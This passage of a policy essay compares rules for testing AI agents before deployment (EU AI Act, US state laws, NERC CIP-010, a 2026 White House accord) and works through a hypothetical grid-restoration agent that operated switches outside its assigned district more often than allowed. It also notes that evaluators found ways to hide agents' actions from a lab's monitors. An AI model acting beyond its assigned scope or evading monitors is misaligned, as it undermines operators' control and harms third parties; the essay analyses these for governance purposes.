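North American grid operators also have mandatory cybersecurity standards from NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability. One of these, CIP-010, requires operators to test a change to the basic configuration of their most critical control systems before making it, normally in a test environment, and to record how that environment differs from production. Operators check only that the change doesn't weaken their security controls, so an agent with poor judgement could pass. But requiring them to record the differences would be just as valuable in a stress test.

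| Rule | Does it require a test? | Does it fix a threshold? | Who sets the threshold? | Can it stop deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for critical infrastructure) | Yes, before use | No, but there must be one | The provider | Yes, through the provider's own check and later orders from an authority |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Nobody | No |
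| New York's RAISE Act | No particular test | No | The developer, in its safety framework | No, although the state can seek fines |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Recommends one | No | The operator | No |
| NERC's CIP-010 | Yes, for changes to the most critical systems | No | The operator, within the standard | It forbids an untested change, but doesn't judge an agent's behaviour |
| White House accord | No particular test | No | Each company | No |

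### What the companies have promised

The White House accord in the last row is the main voluntary commitment in the United States. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee oversee all of this work.

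The US AI accord aims in part to prevent models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways, which is very close to preventing scope violations. But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could both comply while one tolerates ten times as many violations as the other.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder. Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent and Amazon sells Kiro, so two of the best-known sellers of agents that operate infrastructure are not signatories. Crowell & Moring add that the text also refers to companies "deploying" frontier models, a far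 larger group than those training them, and that it isn't clear whether the deployers will adopt it.

In December the administration and the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against, which could be useful if the companies ask the auditors for advice on the standards.

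The accord has no formal enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law may still give it some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. If a lab tells customers that it blocks every model that fails a certain test, then secretly overrides the block, the commission could argue that the lab deceived them.

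Common thresholds carry a legal risk. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A standard set by a public body would mostly avoid the antitrust problem. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation, but the accord says only that its measures may become law "over time".

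The government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026. The scheme's rules are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting between the White House and the largest AI companies that was meant to end confusion about the rules. In September, a group of organisations asked for the rules to be published, arguing that Congress needs to see them while it writes its own (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

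As with bank stress tests, the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish what counts as failing and what happens afterwards. Without that information, a small lab can't prepare, and the public can't tell whether the government has ever asked a company to hold a model back.

Outside testers who work within a company, instead of visiting for a few days before a launch, would address the secrecy inside the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed these "embedded evaluators" in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

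An evaluator who is at the lab all year could see failed tests that the lab never publishes and check whether the lab changed a threshold after seeing the score. METR and Redwood Research found ways to hide agents' actions from OpenAI's monitors during their pilot review, which suggests this kind of access is worth having. Year-round access can also make evaluators less independent, as they get to know the staff and come to depend on the lab's goodwill.

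Access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a release. A lab could give them that power by promising in advance to hold back any model that fails a published threshold, as measured by the evaluators. The lab could keep an override, provided the evaluators were free to announce that the lab had used it.

The Singapore Consensus has a broader principle, "validated deployment", under which the criteria for releasing an agent depend on its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from leading labs and government institutes. Bengio and colleagues also want criteria for updating and withdrawing agents, and they want approval reassessed while the agent works. They cite the US standards agency NIST, whose voluntary risk framework calls for reviewing risk thresholds as part of an explicit "go/no-go" decision. The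 Consensus, which describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy, doesn't set any thresholds or specify who may override them.

### A narrow failure at a power-grid operator

Suppose a regional grid operator in the United States buys an agent in early 2027 to restore power after storms. A software vendor built the agent on a model from a lab that signed the accord. The agent reads sensor data, works out which lines are damaged, and opens and closes switches to route electricity around them.

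The operator stages 300 storms on a simulated grid, having written down three conditions beforehand:

| Condition | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storms after which power returns safely and in time | At least 285 | 291 |
| Switches operated outside the assigned district | At most 3 | 4 |
| Power sent to a line where a crew is working | None (a hard block) | 0 |

In the four scope violations, the agent opened a switch in the neighbouring district to relieve an overloaded line. No customer lost power in the simulation. The storm season begins in three weeks, and the manager responsible for the project wants an override.

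Neither the lab nor the vendor can settle the matter. The lab tested the model in general, not on this grid. The accord requires the lab to hire an auditor, but the auditor examines the lab's controls, not the operator's switches. The vendor might argue that one violation too many is bad luck. Statistically it has a point, since a second test of the same agent could easily produce three violations, but it could also easily produce six.

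State law doesn't decide the question either. In California, the operator could hire an evaluator once the new system is running but wouldn't have to. If the agent later caused a fire, a court could consider the evaluator's report but wouldn't be bound by it. New York's law would apply to the lab, not the operator.

The federal rules add pressure on the operator but leave the decision to it. If the agent changes the configuration of a critical control system, CIP-010 requires a test of the security controls, and these 300 storms don't replace that test. CISA's guidance advises against letting a language model make any safety decisions. The operator could follow that advice by having the agent recommend switching plans for a human controller to carry out.

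The decision to override belongs almost entirely to the operator, but its neighbour shares the risk, since all four violations affected the neighbour's switches. If the agent had fallen just short on restoring power, the operator would have had a better case for accepting the result, because the slower repairs would mostly have affected its own customers and its own regulator could have asked about them. The operator has no right to accept a risk on behalf of the neighbouring district, so a good override rule would require the neighbour's consent or a regulator's approval.

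A better option than an override is for the operator to block the agent's commands to switches outside its district, then stage new storms to check that the agent still restores power and doesn't look for another route to those switches. If three weeks isn't long enough, the agent can spend the first storm season making recommendations.

The same case could arise in an EU country in 2028, with an agent that counts as a safety component. If the operator itself adapted a general-purpose model for this job, the Act would treat the operator as the provider. It would have to test the agent against thresholds it had defined beforehand, and it couldn't honestly declare that the agent met them. Raising the limit to four after the test wouldn't help. Only a national authority could grant an emergency exception.

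But if the operator had set the limit at six from the start, the same agent would have passed. The Act requires thresholds to be appropriate, so an authority could object to an absurdly lenient one, but it might struggle to prove that six is too many and three is not. An operator that expects trouble from a strict threshold therefore has a reason to choose a lenient one. A grid regulator could remove that reason by setting a single maximum for switching outside an agent's district and applying it to every operator whose lines connect.
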